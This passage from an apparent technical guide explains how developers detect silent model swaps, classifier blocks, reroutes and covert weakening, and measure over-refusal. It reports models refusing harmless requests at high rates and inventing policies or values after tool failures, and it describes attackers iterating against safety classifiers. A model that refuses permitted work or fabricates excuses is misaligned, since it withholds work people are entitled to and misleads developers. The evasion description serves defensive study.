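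Running both versions on the same tasks can reduce the number considerably. Tasks that both versions pass or both fail then say nothing about which is better, and only the disagreements count. If *d* is the share of tasks on which the two versions get different results, the number of tasks is approximately

*n* = 7.85 × (*d* − 0.03²) / 0.03²

| Share of tasks with different results | Old passes, new fails | Old fails, new passes | Tasks needed |
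|---|---|---|---|
| 20.4% | 11.7% | 8.7% | 1,770 |
| 10% | 6.5% | 3.5% | 860 |
| 5% | 4% | 1% | 430 |

The top row assumes that the two versions' results are unrelated, in which case pairing saves nothing. In practice, a task that is hard for one version is usually hard for the other, so pairing does produce a saving. Running 43 tasks ten times each would give a good estimate for those tasks, but it can't replace running 430 different ones, because the 43 may not include the kind of task that has got worse.

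The same arithmetic helps explain why Anthropic's routing bug went unnoticed for weeks. Suppose a model normally succeeds 90% of the time and every misrouted request fails, which is far worse than what really happened. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the success rate falls only to 89.3%, and detecting that drop takes about 28,000 runs before the change and 28,000 after. At the peak of 16%, just over 100 runs before and after would be enough. These figures also assume that requests are misrouted independently of one another. With sticky routing, a thousand requests in one long conversation may test only one server.

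### Comparing the text itself

Counting passes and failures discards most of the information in an answer. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) compares the text directly. The method takes answers to the same prompts from a model known to be genuine and from the API, and tests whether the two sets could have come from the same source.

The comparison uses a measure called maximum mean discrepancy, or MMD:

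MMD = E[*k*(*p*, *p*′)] + E[*k*(*q*, *q*′)] − 2E[*k*(*p*, *q*)]

In this formula, *p* and *p*′ are two answers from the genuine model to the same prompt, *q* and *q*′ are two from the API, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function *k* measures how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues got the best results by counting the positions at which both answers have the same token. If the API serves the genuine model, answers from different sources match as often as answers from the same source, and the MMD is zero.

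For example, the genuine model might answer a prompt "yes" 60% of the time and "no" 40%, while the API answers "yes" 80% of the time and "no" 20%. Two genuine answers then match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), two API answers match 68% of the time, and a genuine answer matches an API answer 56% of the time. The MMD is 0.52 + 0.68 − 2 × 0.56 = 0.08.

With a limited number of answers, chance alone will produce some difference. To allow for this, the developer can pool all the answers, split them randomly into two groups and recalculate the MMD, repeating the process perhaps 1,000 times. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the original, the two sources probably differ.

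In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test typically had a 77% chance of detecting that a model had been quantised (stored with fewer digits) or watermarked. Gao and colleagues then used it, at a stricter 1% significance level, to check nine companies that hosted Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. It flagged 11 of 31 endpoints (an endpoint is one company's version of one model).

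| Company | Endpoints tested | Endpoints flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 4 | 4 |
| Amazon | 4 | 3 |
| Groq | 4 | 2 |
| Fireworks | 4 | 1 |
| Replicate | 2 | 1 |
| Azure, Deepinfra, Together | 4 each | 0 |
| Anyscale | 1 | 0 |

Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. That doesn't mean Perplexity had swapped the model. Its answers were less varied than the originals, which is also what a lower temperature would produce, although the researchers had asked for a temperature of 1. (Liang is a co-founder of Together, which passed every test. The paper discloses this, and says that the company did not see the results before publication.)

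Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, found this kind of test less reliable. It detected quantised versions of smaller Llama models less than 20% of the time. It did better with larger models, but a host could make it no better than chance by using the quantised version for only a fifth of requests. Different serving software could also cause the test to report a change when the model was genuine.

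Other methods that rely on text did worse. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to tell the answers of quantised models from those of the originals, but the classifiers were right about 50% of the time, the same as guessing. Asking a model what it is doesn't work either, because models can rarely report their own size or precision correctly, and a system prompt can instruct them to give another name. Benchmark scores were mostly too close to tell the models apart. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general knowledge test and its quantised version scored 77.8%. A difference that small wouldn't matter for many products, but quantising the 8B model lowered its score on a mathematics test from 20.4% to 15.2%.

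### Checking resellers

Companies that resell access to other vendors' models can save a lot of money by secretly serving a cheaper one. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey in which 45.8% of resellers' endpoints failed an identity check. One of the endpoints that failed was sold as GPT-5 but served GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model. The percentage comes from 24 endpoints belonging to only three resellers, so it is not a good estimate for the whole market.

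Wang and colleagues found that tests based on a model's text can wrongly indicate that an honest reseller has swapped the model. If the reseller adds its own system prompt, the wording of the genuine model's answers changes, and in their experiments the MMD test then reported a different model 67% of the time. Their own method offers the model several tools that do the same job, such as three email services, and records which one it picks. Models' choices among such tools are stable, and a system prompt affects them less than it affects wording. The method distinguished all 630 pairs of different models in the study and raised a false alarm in 7% of the cases with an added prompt, although the researchers tried added prompts on only five small models.

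Whether an alarm of this kind is false depends on what the developer wants to know. A developer about to accuse a reseller of fraud needs to be sure that the model itself is different. But one trying to find out why an assistant has started refusing questions about doses would want to know about a hidden system prompt, so the more sensitive test is better for that purpose.

*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a statistical test based on models' preferences among random numbers, letters and colours. The web page that GPT-6 Astra's users turned to in September 2026 used the same idea, but with three challenges rather than the 250 requests this test sends. Each audit costs less than five cents. The test detected most swaps among 16 models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but some models also failed it after a small change of settings,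 even though they had not been swapped.

The test needs trustworthy answers to compare with. A customer of a reseller can get them from the vendor's own API. A customer who suspects the vendor itself can use only answers they saved earlier, which is another reason to keep some. A dishonest reseller can learn to recognise the test's questions and send those to the genuine model. Cai and colleagues suggest using secure hardware that can prove which model is running. The hardware reduced one busy test server's output by less than 3%, but the company running the model has to agree to install it.

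### Watching for changes

A developer who wants to know when something changes has to keep testing, and the cost adds up. One project spent $5 a day running a standard benchmark on five models four times a day, and gave up after 40 days.

Log-probability tracking is far cheaper. Some APIs will return the logarithms of the probabilities that the model gave to its most likely tokens. Chauvin and colleagues sent the single letter "x", asked for one token in reply and recorded these values. They repeated this and compared two periods with

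*S* = the average, over all the tokens, of |mean log-probability before − mean log-probability after|

A shuffling test like the one for MMD shows whether *S* is larger than chance would explain. This works because almost any change to a model's weights slightly alters all its probabilities, including those for a meaningless prompt. The method could often detect a single step of extra training. Checking a model every hour for a year would cost about 14 cents, compared with $146 for the MMD test. The method's main weakness is that it needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints the researchers could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many hosts, supplied them.

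*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a way to do without them. The method looks for prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. At a very low temperature, the software picks the leading token nearly every time, even if its lead is small. If one token's score is 0.01 ahead, its chance of being picked over the other is 50.25% at a temperature of 1, but 99.995% at 0.001. A tied prompt therefore produces both tokens about equally often until a tiny change in the model breaks the tie, after which it nearly always produces the same one.

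Three answers to a tied prompt will all match by chance a quarter of the time, so the method uses five such prompts and averages the results. It failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning, because the first token wasn't visible. It also requires developers to set the temperature, which OpenAI tells them not to do on GPT-6 Astra.

A developer who runs a test at the 5% level every day for a year will get about 18 false alarms if nothing changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with e-values, which are scores that average no more than 1 as long as nothing has changed. The developer keeps a running product of the scores. If nothing has changed, the chance that the product ever reaches 20 is at most 5%, however often the developer checks.

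These methods have found suspected changes that hosts did not explain. Chauvin and colleagues tracked log-probabilities on 189 endpoints for more than four months in 2025 and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open-weight models. None were on the 19 OpenAI endpoints. They had no independent way to confirm the changes, so they wrote to some of the hosts. xAI and Fireworks didn't reply. Lambda and Nebius said they couldn't share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly.

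The 2026 method found lasting changes on eight of 53 endpoints in 23 days. One was publicly explained in Together's changelog, which recorded that on January 29 the company had begun to answer requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with a newer one twice the size. Developers who hadn't read the changelog were still requesting the old model by name and didn't know why their assistant had started to behave differently.

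## Safety classifiers that block, reroute or weaken answers

Safety classifiers can have an effect similar to a host replacing the model behind an unchanged name, but on a single request rather than for every customer who requests that name. If a classifier flags a request or an answer, the vendor may block the answer, get one from another model, or deliberately weaken it.

A block usually comes with a label, such as an error code or a refusal field, and developers can identify a labelled block from one response. Rerouting produces an ordinary-looking answer, but the response usually includes the name of the model that wrote it, so developers can detect rerouting if they log that name. A weakened answer seems to come from the requested model working normally. Nothing in the response shows otherwise, so developers can't tell from a single answer that the vendor weakened it.

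### How a classifier flags a request

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a two-stage screen for harmful cybersecurity work. A small detector called a probe checks all traffic by reading the numbers the model computes as it processes text. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, and Anthropic uses both results to decide whether to block the conversation.

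Because this system judges whole conversations, the last message may not be the one that caused a block. A developer who copies that message into a new conversation may get a normal answer and conclude that the block was random. Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026), in *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, warn that resending the whole conversation triggers the block again, because the offending material is still in the history. There may be no single word to remove, since the probe doesn't use a list of banned terms.

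### Anthropic's refusal and fallback fields

When Anthropic blocks a request, its response includes a `stop_reason` of "refusal" and a `stop_details` field, which gives a category and a short explanation. Anthropic currently lists five categories.

| Category | What it covers | Does Anthropic charge for a refusal before any output? |
|---|---|---|
| `cyber` | Possible cyber harm, such as malware | No |
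| `bio` | Possible biological harm, such as dangerous laboratory methods | Yes |
| `frontier_llm` | Help with developing competing AI models | Yes |
| `reasoning_extraction` | Requests for the model's internal reasoning in its answer | Yes |
| `general_harms` | Other areas of the usage policy | No |

The category can also be null, meaning the refusal doesn't fit any named category. Code that detects refusals by category name will miss these, so Anthropic tells developers to check `stop_reason` instead.

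The `reasoning_extraction` category can block requests that have nothing to do with dangerous subjects. Suppose the clinic's developer adds a field called "reasoning" to the assistant's output so that a pharmacist can check the arithmetic. The classifier might then block many questions, even though none of the doses is unsafe. Anthropic recommends no fallback model for this category, so the developer has to change the prompt, for example by asking for a short explanation of the result instead. The instruction that triggers the block may also be in a tool description, where someone rereading only the system prompt would miss it.

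For most other refusals, developers can set up a fallback in the request by naming up to three models or letting Anthropic choose. The response then records the switch in three places. The `model` field names the model that answered. A `fallback` block marks where one model took over and gives the category that triggered the switch. The `usage.iterations` list records every attempt and labels the fallback model's attempt `fallback_message`.

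*Fallbacks*, a UK AI Security Institute guide to the Inspect evaluation framework, states that the API does not report the category when a fallback model answers. Anthropic's current examples include the category, so the guide may describe an older format. A developer who needs the category can check a real response.

Fallbacks are harder to spot in later turns. Once a conversation has fallen back, the API records which model served it and sends later requests straight to that model for about an hour. This avoids paying for an attempt that the classifier would probably block again. But since no model declined the new request, the response contains no `fallback` block. For example, if a nurse triggers a fallback by asking about a dangerous overdose and then asks an ordinary question about syrup, the fallback model answers both, but only the first response contains the block. The `model` field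 and `usage.iterations` still identify the fallback model in the second response.

This routing is not guaranteed, so the requested model can resume answering at any time. To a user, the assistant might seem to get worse mid-conversation and then recover for no reason.

A fallback model may also do worse than if it had handled the whole task. It usually can't read the requested model's earlier reasoning, so the API drops that reasoning. The fallback model can then see what the requested model did but not why, much like Claude Code after the bug that affected idle sessions. In a long task, the switch could therefore reduce performance by more than the difference in ability between the two models.

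A fallback can also fail because the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, in which case the API returns the original refusal. A developer may then see a refusal for a request that was answered the day before and wrongly conclude that the classifier has become stricter.

### Logging mistakes

Several common mistakes make these events look like a lack of ability.

| Mistake | What the log misses | What the developer may conclude |
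|---|---|---|
| Watching only for error codes | Refusals, which arrive as successes | The model returns empty answers |
| Giving every refusal a score of zero | The difference between blocked and failed tasks | The model can't do the task |
| Recording the requested model | Answers from the fallback model | The requested model is unreliable |
| Counting only `fallback` blocks | Later turns sent straight to the fallback model | The model gets worse in long conversations |
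| Reading the model's name only at the start of a stream | A switch partway through an answer | The model loses its way |
| Keeping a tool call that a block cut short | The reason the call is incomplete | The model can't write valid JSON |
| Setting up a fallback only for the main agent | Refusals sent to its subagents | The subagents aren't capable enough |

The second mistake can happen by default in Inspect, where a refusal normally ends the attempt, which is then scored, typically as zero. UK AISI describes this as "indistinguishable from a genuine failure of the task". Developers can set Inspect to raise an error instead, and can filter its results to find every attempt that involved a fallback model.

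Anthropic recommends that products in production record one event for each refusal and another for each answer from a fallback model, then track the gap between the two counts. A growing gap would mean more users were getting no answer, even if the server's error rate stayed at zero.

Testing the same request in Claude's consumer app can also mislead developers. When Fable 5 launched, the app automatically switched to Claude Opus 4.8 after a classifier flagged a request, whereas the API returned a refusal unless the developer had set up a fallback. A developer who got an answer in the app therefore couldn't conclude that Fable 5 had written it, or that the API should have returned one too.

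### OpenAI's signals

OpenAI's API reports cybersecurity blocks as errors with the code `cyber_policy`. An error is harder to overlook than a refusal inside a successful response, although a harness that turns every error into "Sorry, I can't help" will still hide it. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, the error can also arrive partway through a streamed answer for customers whose agreements with OpenAI prevent it from retaining their data.

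Repeated flags can lead to a temporary loss of access to the model. If a company sends a separate `safety_identifier` for each of its users, OpenAI can restrict only the user responsible, after warnings and a human review. Without those identifiers, OpenAI may restrict the whole organisation. One user's security experiments could then stop the company's assistant from working for everyone else, and nothing in the other users' requests would show why.

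Codex has its own safeguards, which can affect speed as well as content. OpenAI explained in its guidance for the GPT-5.6 models that a flagged request may wait for an additional check, after which the user sees either the answer or the message "This content can't be shown". An account with many risky requests may temporarily get these checks on every request to GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, whatever the subject. A programmer who ran security tests on Monday could therefore find the agent slow at designing a web page on Tuesday and mistake the delay for a server problem.

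While waiting, the user may be able to retry with GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster but less capable model. OpenAI promised that this control would not switch models silently. Silent switching had been a complaint about Codex a few months earlier.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the model named in the logs

On February 12, 2026, a developer noticed that GPT-5.3-Codex had become much slower that afternoon and felt different. They turned on Codex's logs and found `gpt-5.2-2025-12-11` listed as the model for a completed response, according to their Hacker News post, *Ask HN* (2026).

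OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex a week earlier. It was the first model OpenAI rated as having high cybersecurity capability, and classifiers were monitoring its use for suspicious activity. A statement quoted in *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, attributed the rerouting to these checks. Users could verify their identity to regain access, and OpenAI planned to add rerouting notices to Codex. Until then, users who didn't read the logs had no explicit sign that they had been rerouted.

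The log line was much better evidence of a model switch than the apparent slowness that had prompted the search. Another user in the forum thread had complained that GPT-5.3-Codex itself was about three times slower than its predecessor, so a slow answer didn't show which model was running. The log did, but it didn't show why OpenAI had switched models. A safety flag, a shortage of computing power or a routing fault could have put the same name there. Developers needed OpenAI's explanation to tell these causes apart, and even that left some cases unclear. One person in the Hacker News discussion reported that the problem had returned although they had verified their identity.

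*Codex CLI Cyber Safety* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that by the end of April, Codex showed users a notice when it rerouted them. Vaughan also describes GPT-5.2 as more likely to refuse security work. A classifier could therefore send a legitimate request to GPT-5.2, which might then write its own refusal. To the user, this would look like caution trained into GPT-5.3-Codex, even though that model never received the request.

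OpenAI's trial router in ChatGPT had caused similar confusion in September 2025, when it moved some GPT-4o conversations to other models. OpenAI said that ChatGPT would name the active model when asked, but users had to suspect that the model had changed before they would think to ask.

### False positives

Some harmless requests closely resemble harmful ones. OpenAI's *Trusted access for cyber* gives the example "find vulnerabilities in my code", which could come from someone fixing a program or someone planning to attack it. OpenAI warned that while it was still adjusting its monitors, they might affect legitimate developers.

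Vaughan collected complaints from Codex's GitHub page about flags that are harder to attribute to ambiguous requests. One user was rearranging a program's interface, another was preparing a model for a machine-learning competition, and a third was working on a video downloader that used their browser cookies. These are the users' own accounts. An earlier request in the same conversation could have triggered the flag, though it would be odd if all of them had overlooked such a request.

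Anthropic chose to accept many false positives when it launched Fable 5. Bricken and colleagues describe the classifiers as deliberately conservative, triggering a fallback on every topic related to biology or cybersecurity. Anthropic reported in its launch announcement, quoted in Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables*, that fewer than 5% of sessions involved a fallback. The figure doesn't show how many of those fallbacks were mistakes.

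Even when a classifier is quite accurate, most of its flags can be mistakes. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and the classifier flags 95% of harmful requests and 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 requests, it will flag 95 that are harmful and 999 that are harmless, so about 91% of its flags will be false positives. Some developers will also get more false positives than others. A company that tests networks may see them every day, while one that makes accounting software may never see any.

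Anthropic's billing rules give a rough idea of where false positives are more common. As of September 2026, the company charges for early refusals only in categories where it measures "low volumes of false positives", which excludes `cyber` and `general_harms`. But a low volume of false positives isn't necessarily a low rate. If a category makes up only a few requests in 10,000, half of its refusals could be mistakes and the volume would still be low.

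Vaughan advises developers to explain their defensive purpose in the prompt and in the project's instruction file, but reports no test of whether this reduces flags. A developer could test it by sending the same few harmless requests with and without the explanation, keeping the number small because repeated flags can restrict an account. OpenAI also suggests narrowing a request and describing a defensive goal, but warns that rewording a request doesn't change whether OpenAI allows it.

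### Claude Fable 5 and the safeguard with no label

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. The launch announcement listed three areas in which classifiers would send requests to Opus 4.8: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation, which means using a model's output to train another. Anthropic promised to tell users whenever this happened.

The 319-page system card described a fourth restriction that the announcement had left out. Anthropic would limit Fable 5's effectiveness at frontier model development, such as building the systems used to train large models or designing specialised chips. This safeguard would "not be visible to the user", according to the original wording reproduced in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* (Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but Anthropic would make the answer less useful by changing the prompt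 or the model's internal workings.

Anthropic gave two reasons for restricting this work. It feared speeding up other companies that might build equally dangerous systems without adequate safeguards. Its terms also already banned customers from using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical restriction would affect even customers willing to break those terms.

The company estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations. Those organisations could have a large share of their answers weakened. If 0.1% of organisations sent all the affected requests and had average traffic, the share would be about 30%. They may well send more traffic than average, which would lower that figure.

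Critics objected within hours. Nathan Lambert, a researcher who works on open models, wrote in Interconnects that he could no longer trust the best available model in his own field. He also asked why Anthropic hadn't used a visible classifier, as it had for the other areas. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) quotes several other critics. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, thought the policy strengthened the argument that AI companies use safety to justify monopolistic behaviour. Jeremy Howard of the non-profit Fast AI objected that Anthropic would keep using its top model for frontier research while hindering everyone else's.

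By the next day, Anthropic had apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff" and decided to make the safeguard visible. It warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The revised system card, dated June 11, describes a classifier that works like the others. When it triggers, the apps fall back to an Opus model and the API returns a labelled refusal. The category is named `frontier_llm` in Anthropic's current documentation.

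One later report shows that a user may not be able to tell from the quality of an answer that they have been switched to another model. A user commenting on *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) described being switched to Opus 4.8 while checking the mathematics in a published machine-learning paper. Opus 4.8's work was so good that the user would not have noticed the switch without being notified. The switch was probably a false positive, and under the original policy the user could not have reported it.

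Anthropic also reports in the revised card that early prototypes of the safeguard caused repeated failures in the model's reasoning. It noted this out of concern for the model's welfare, and said that the version it launched caused no increase in apparent distress. To a developer, such failures would look like a lack of ability.

### The argument over concealment

In the system card, Anthropic explained why it restricted this work but not why it hid the restriction. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* offers a likely reason. People who try to get around a classifier often send many versions of a request and use each result to improve the next. If restricted answers are labeled, they can see immediately whether a version got through. The UK AI Security Institute had recently published a method that used this kind of feedback to defeat Anthropic's classifiers.

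Without a label, the attacker has to judge whether an answer is slightly worse than it should be. That takes much more work, because detecting a small drop in quality requires many runs.

One commenter replied that a well-funded foreign laboratory would study the weakened answers for a few hours, learn to recognise them and treat them as refusals. Another doubted this, because an outsider who had never seen Fable 5's full ability in the field would have nothing to compare the answers with. The second commenter is probably right about subtle weakening, but a large laboratory could still run far more tests than an ordinary developer. According to the essay, Anthropic used visible labels for cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could arguably do more harm. If concealment gave much better protection, Anthropic would probably have used it in those fields first.

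The argument against concealing the safeguard is that developers get another possible explanation for every poor answer and no way to check it. A defender of the policy could reply that it was narrow and that Anthropic had disclosed it, which is a good reply for most people. If normal answers fail 10% of the time, the safeguard affects 0.03% of requests, and every affected answer fails, only about one failure in 330 would be due to the safeguard.

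If the safeguard affected 30% of requests from someone who builds training systems, however, it would account for about 81% of the failures. Anthropic had not published exactly which requests triggered the safeguard, so many researchers couldn't tell which group they belonged to. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* reports that its author spoke to friends working on AI safety, and almost none could tell whether their own research would trigger it.

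Hiding flags from users also prevents them from helping to correct the classifier. Anthropic could have reviewed flagged requests itself, but it would often have lacked the context to know which ones were harmless. If users can see when the classifier flags them, those it flags wrongly have a reason to complain and a specific error to report.

The objections seem stronger than the defence in this case. The laboratories that most worried Anthropic were best able to pay for repeated tests, while a small research group would have struggled to find out why its code kept failing. A vendor could still slow down attackers without disguising the result by limiting how often an account may trigger a classifier, as OpenAI does.

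### Comparing Fable 5 with Mythos 5

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, but Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers only to selected partners, runs without some of Fable 5's safeguards. Any difference between their scores on the same test is therefore due to the safeguards or chance. Anthropic published scores for both on several tests, along with scores for Opus 4.8, the fallback model.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 |
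|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing problems in real software) | 95.5% | 95% | 88.6% |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder problems of the same kind) | 80.3% | 80% | 69.2% |
| OSWorld-Verified (operating a computer) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 83.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (tasks on a command line) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 82.7% |

The scores are nearly identical except on Terminal-Bench, where a classifier stopped Fable 5 in 20.9% of attempts and Opus 4.8 took over. If the other attempts succeeded at Mythos 5's average rate, the interrupted ones succeeded about 70% of the time, compared with Opus 4.8's usual 82.7%. The interrupted tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse because it started partway through. Chance probably also explains part of the gap.

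The result also depends heavily on how the tester handles refusals. With fallback, Fable 5 scores slightly higher on Terminal-Bench than the 83.4% that Anthropic lists for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If there were no fallback and every refusal counted as zero, Fable 5 would have scored roughly 70%, and a tester who didn't check for refusals would wrongly rank it below GPT-5.5.

In cybersecurity, the safeguards hide much more. On ExploitBench, which tests how far a model can get in exploiting flaws in a browser's code, Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 of 16 steps and Opus 4.8 averaged 5.56. Fable 5's classifiers flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 would perform almost the same as Opus 4.8 on such tasks and didn't report separate scores for it.

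It also left out Fable 5's score on ProgramBench, which tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation, because the cyber classifiers block that kind of work. The same classifiers could block a developer trying to recover a company's lost source code.

An outside developer with access only to Fable 5 could see the refusals but couldn't measure how well the model could do the refused tasks. Even a comparison with Mythos 5 gives only part of the answer, because any caution trained into the shared weights affects both models and doesn't show up in the gap between their scores.

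## Telling trained-in refusal from lack of ability

Caution trained into a model's weights usually comes with no label, unlike a classifier's block. The model declines in its own words, or answers vaguely and leaves things out. A developer who has ruled out the prompt, the harness, the servers and the classifiers still has to find out whether the model could have done the task.

### Why the model's own explanation is weak evidence

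When a model replies "I can't", it often means "I won't". *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023), an early test of over-refusal, counts a reply as a full refusal if the model states that it cannot answer, "in the sense of will not". Nearly all of GPT-4's full refusals in that test were some form of "Sorry, but I can't assist with that", which gives no reason. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which sorts refusals by their wording, puts "I don't think I can do this" in the same group as "My guidelines won't allow me to do it".

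A model may give a more specific reason for refusing, but that reason may be false. Sethi, Kenzhebayev and Paturi (2026), in *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, gave models 1,024 tasks in which a tool always returned something unusable. In 14.1% of responses, the model either made up a value or declined and cited an invented policy or limitation. This never happened when the tool reported an error. When the tool reported success but returned missing or damaged data, the rate reached 45.3%. A developer who reads "policy prevents me from sharing this record" might spend a day looking for the policy when the fault is an empty database field.

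Models are also unreliable at identifying what is wrong with a request. *RefusalBench* (2025) tests whether they decline questions that the supplied documents can't answer. GPT-4o wrongly declined more than 60% of the answerable questions and named the correct reason for declining 54.1% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 did better at both.

Refusals for lack of knowledge and refusals for safety may sound alike because models produce them in partly the same way. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) compared what happens inside models during each type and found a shared commitment to declining, along with differences between the two. Developers who use a hosted model can't look inside it for those differences.

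A model's willingness to answer a question also doesn't show that it can answer correctly. Röttger and colleagues count any direct attempt as full compliance, even if it is wrong, so a model could get a perfect score on their safe questions while answering all of them incorrectly.

### Sorting refusals by reason

von Recum, Schnabl and colleagues (2024), in *Cannot or Should Not?*, sorted refusals into 16 categories, most of them under the two headings in the title. The "should not" reasons are the developer's instructions, the law, intellectual property, hazardous information, privacy, and explicit or offensive content. The "cannot" reasons include a medium the model doesn't handle, a missing skill, a faulty premise, missing context, and facts that are too recent or that nobody knows.

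"Cannot" covers much more than gaps in the model's abilities. For example, it includes a refusal that happens because the harness dropped a photograph before it reached the model. Some refusals also involve both inability and training. A text-only model that declines to draw a gory picture could truthfully say that it can't draw or that it was trained to refuse gore.

CoCoNot, the dataset Brahman and colleagues built for *The Art of Saying No*, contains five groups of requests that a model shouldn't simply carry out. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the size of each group.

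| Group | Requests |
|---|---|
| Safety concerns | 2,596 |
| Humanising (treating the model as a person) | 1,500 |
| Incomplete | 1,092 |
| Unsupported (beyond what the model can handle) | 1,049 |
| Indeterminate (no settled answer) | 289 |

Only about 40% of these requests involve safety. A developer who logs every refusal as "safety" would mislabel many replies that correctly point out a missing detail or an impossible request.

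People find it hard to apply such categories. Von Recum and colleagues had four annotators label 501 refusals, and all four agreed on a single category in only 27% of cases. Their best classifier matched the annotators' most common label 52.5% of the time, compared with 52.1% for the best language model they tried. These figures are for choosing among all the categories. Choosing only between "cannot" and "should not" would be easier, but they don't report a score for that. They also deliberately picked unusual refusals, so the refusals in a typical log should be easier to sort.

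Classifying refusals is difficult partly because many give no reason, so the annotators had to infer one from the request. A better classifier would have the same problem. The generated training examples also left out refusals based on a developer's instructions, because few public datasets include system prompts. A developer using the classifier would need to check for that cause separately.

Detecting that a model has refused is much easier. *RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026), a different benchmark with the same name, compared a simple search for refusal phrases with a panel of three language models. The two methods agreed on 97.3% of 150 responses. An automatic count of refusals can therefore be quite accurate, but sorting them by cause automatically needs more caution.

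### How often models refuse harmless requests

XSTest contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, such as "Where can I buy a can of coke?" It also has 200 unsafe questions made by changing the safe ones as little as possible, so that "kill a Python process" becomes "kill a person". The unsafe questions show whether a model scores well on the safe ones by answering everything.

Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 21.6%. When Röttger and colleagues removed its original system prompt, full refusals fell to 14%, so much of the apparent caution came from the prompt rather than from training, though not all of it. Without the prompt, Llama 2 explained how to build a weapon in Minecraft but still refused to help someone beat their partner at checkers.

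These questions soon became too easy for newer models. Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) reported in *OR-Bench* that Llama 3 70B answered nearly all 250 properly. They generated 80,000 replacements by having one model rewrite harmful requests as harmless ones and three others vote on whether the results were safe. Across 32 models, those that rejected more harmful requests also tended to reject more harmless ones (rank correlation 0.89).

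OR-Bench also has a hard set of about 1,000 prompts, each refused by at least three leading models. It is good for comparing models, but a model's refusal rate on such prompts is a poor guide to how often it refuses ordinary traffic.

More recent studies show that the rate of wrongful refusals varies widely by task. *No for Some, Yes for Others* (2025) gave models prompts containing social and demographic personas. On average, the models wrongly refused 14.7% of the time when judging whether text was offensive, but only 1.4% when judging whether one sentence followed from another. On the offensiveness task, rates for individual models ranged from 0% to 87.4%.

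Weidener and colleagues at the company Applied Scientific Intelligence tested 19 models on protein design in May 2026. They wrote 47 sets of three prompts. The prompts in each set were for the same kind of work, but one was about a harmless human protein, one about a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and one about a toxin or a protein from a tightly regulated organism. They sent every prompt five times.

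| Model | Refusals, harmless proteins | Refusals, highest-risk proteins | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 95.3% | 3.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 100% | 23.4 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 87.7% | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 32.3% | 100% | 67.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 17.0% | 13.2 |
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 81.7% | 78.7 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.0% | 1.3% | 1.3 |

The last column measures how well a model separates the two groups. Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V3.2 both score close to zero, although one refused nearly everything and the other almost nothing. The measure counts refusing the highest-risk prompts as correct, which is debatable because those prompts also describe legitimate research.

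Besides the outright refusals, 18% of responses on the harmless proteins left out substantial parts of the task or answered a different version of it. A developer grading those answers for quality could easily attribute their flaws to a lack of ability rather than trained-in refusal.

Anthropic reports far lower rates. Sonnet 4.6 refused 0.40% of Anthropic's own harmless but sensitive requests through the API, compared with 32.3% in the protein study. Anthropic's requests cover 16 policy areas and seven languages. Both figures can be right, but neither predicts how often a clinic's assistant will decline questions about children's syrup, so the clinic needs to measure refusals on its own questions. Anthropic's more recent Fable 5 refused only 0.01% of the same requests through the API, but 0.49% with the system prompt used in Anthropic's consumer app.

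The protein study also can't show how much of the caution came from the model weights rather than a separate classifier. All the Anthropic refusals on a separate set of clearly harmful prompts came back as filtered content, which suggests that a classifier caused many of the refusals in the main test too. When Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts on some of the questions, the refusal rates of two Claude models changed by at most 6.7 percentage points, while those of three other companies' models changed by 27 to 87 points. A separate classifier would probably be less sensitive to the system prompt, but a consistently cautious model could produce the same result.

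All these models came out before GPT-6, and OpenAI and Anthropic have since released several newer ones, so the rates are probably out of date. The differences between subjects are still a good reason not to rely on a single published figure.

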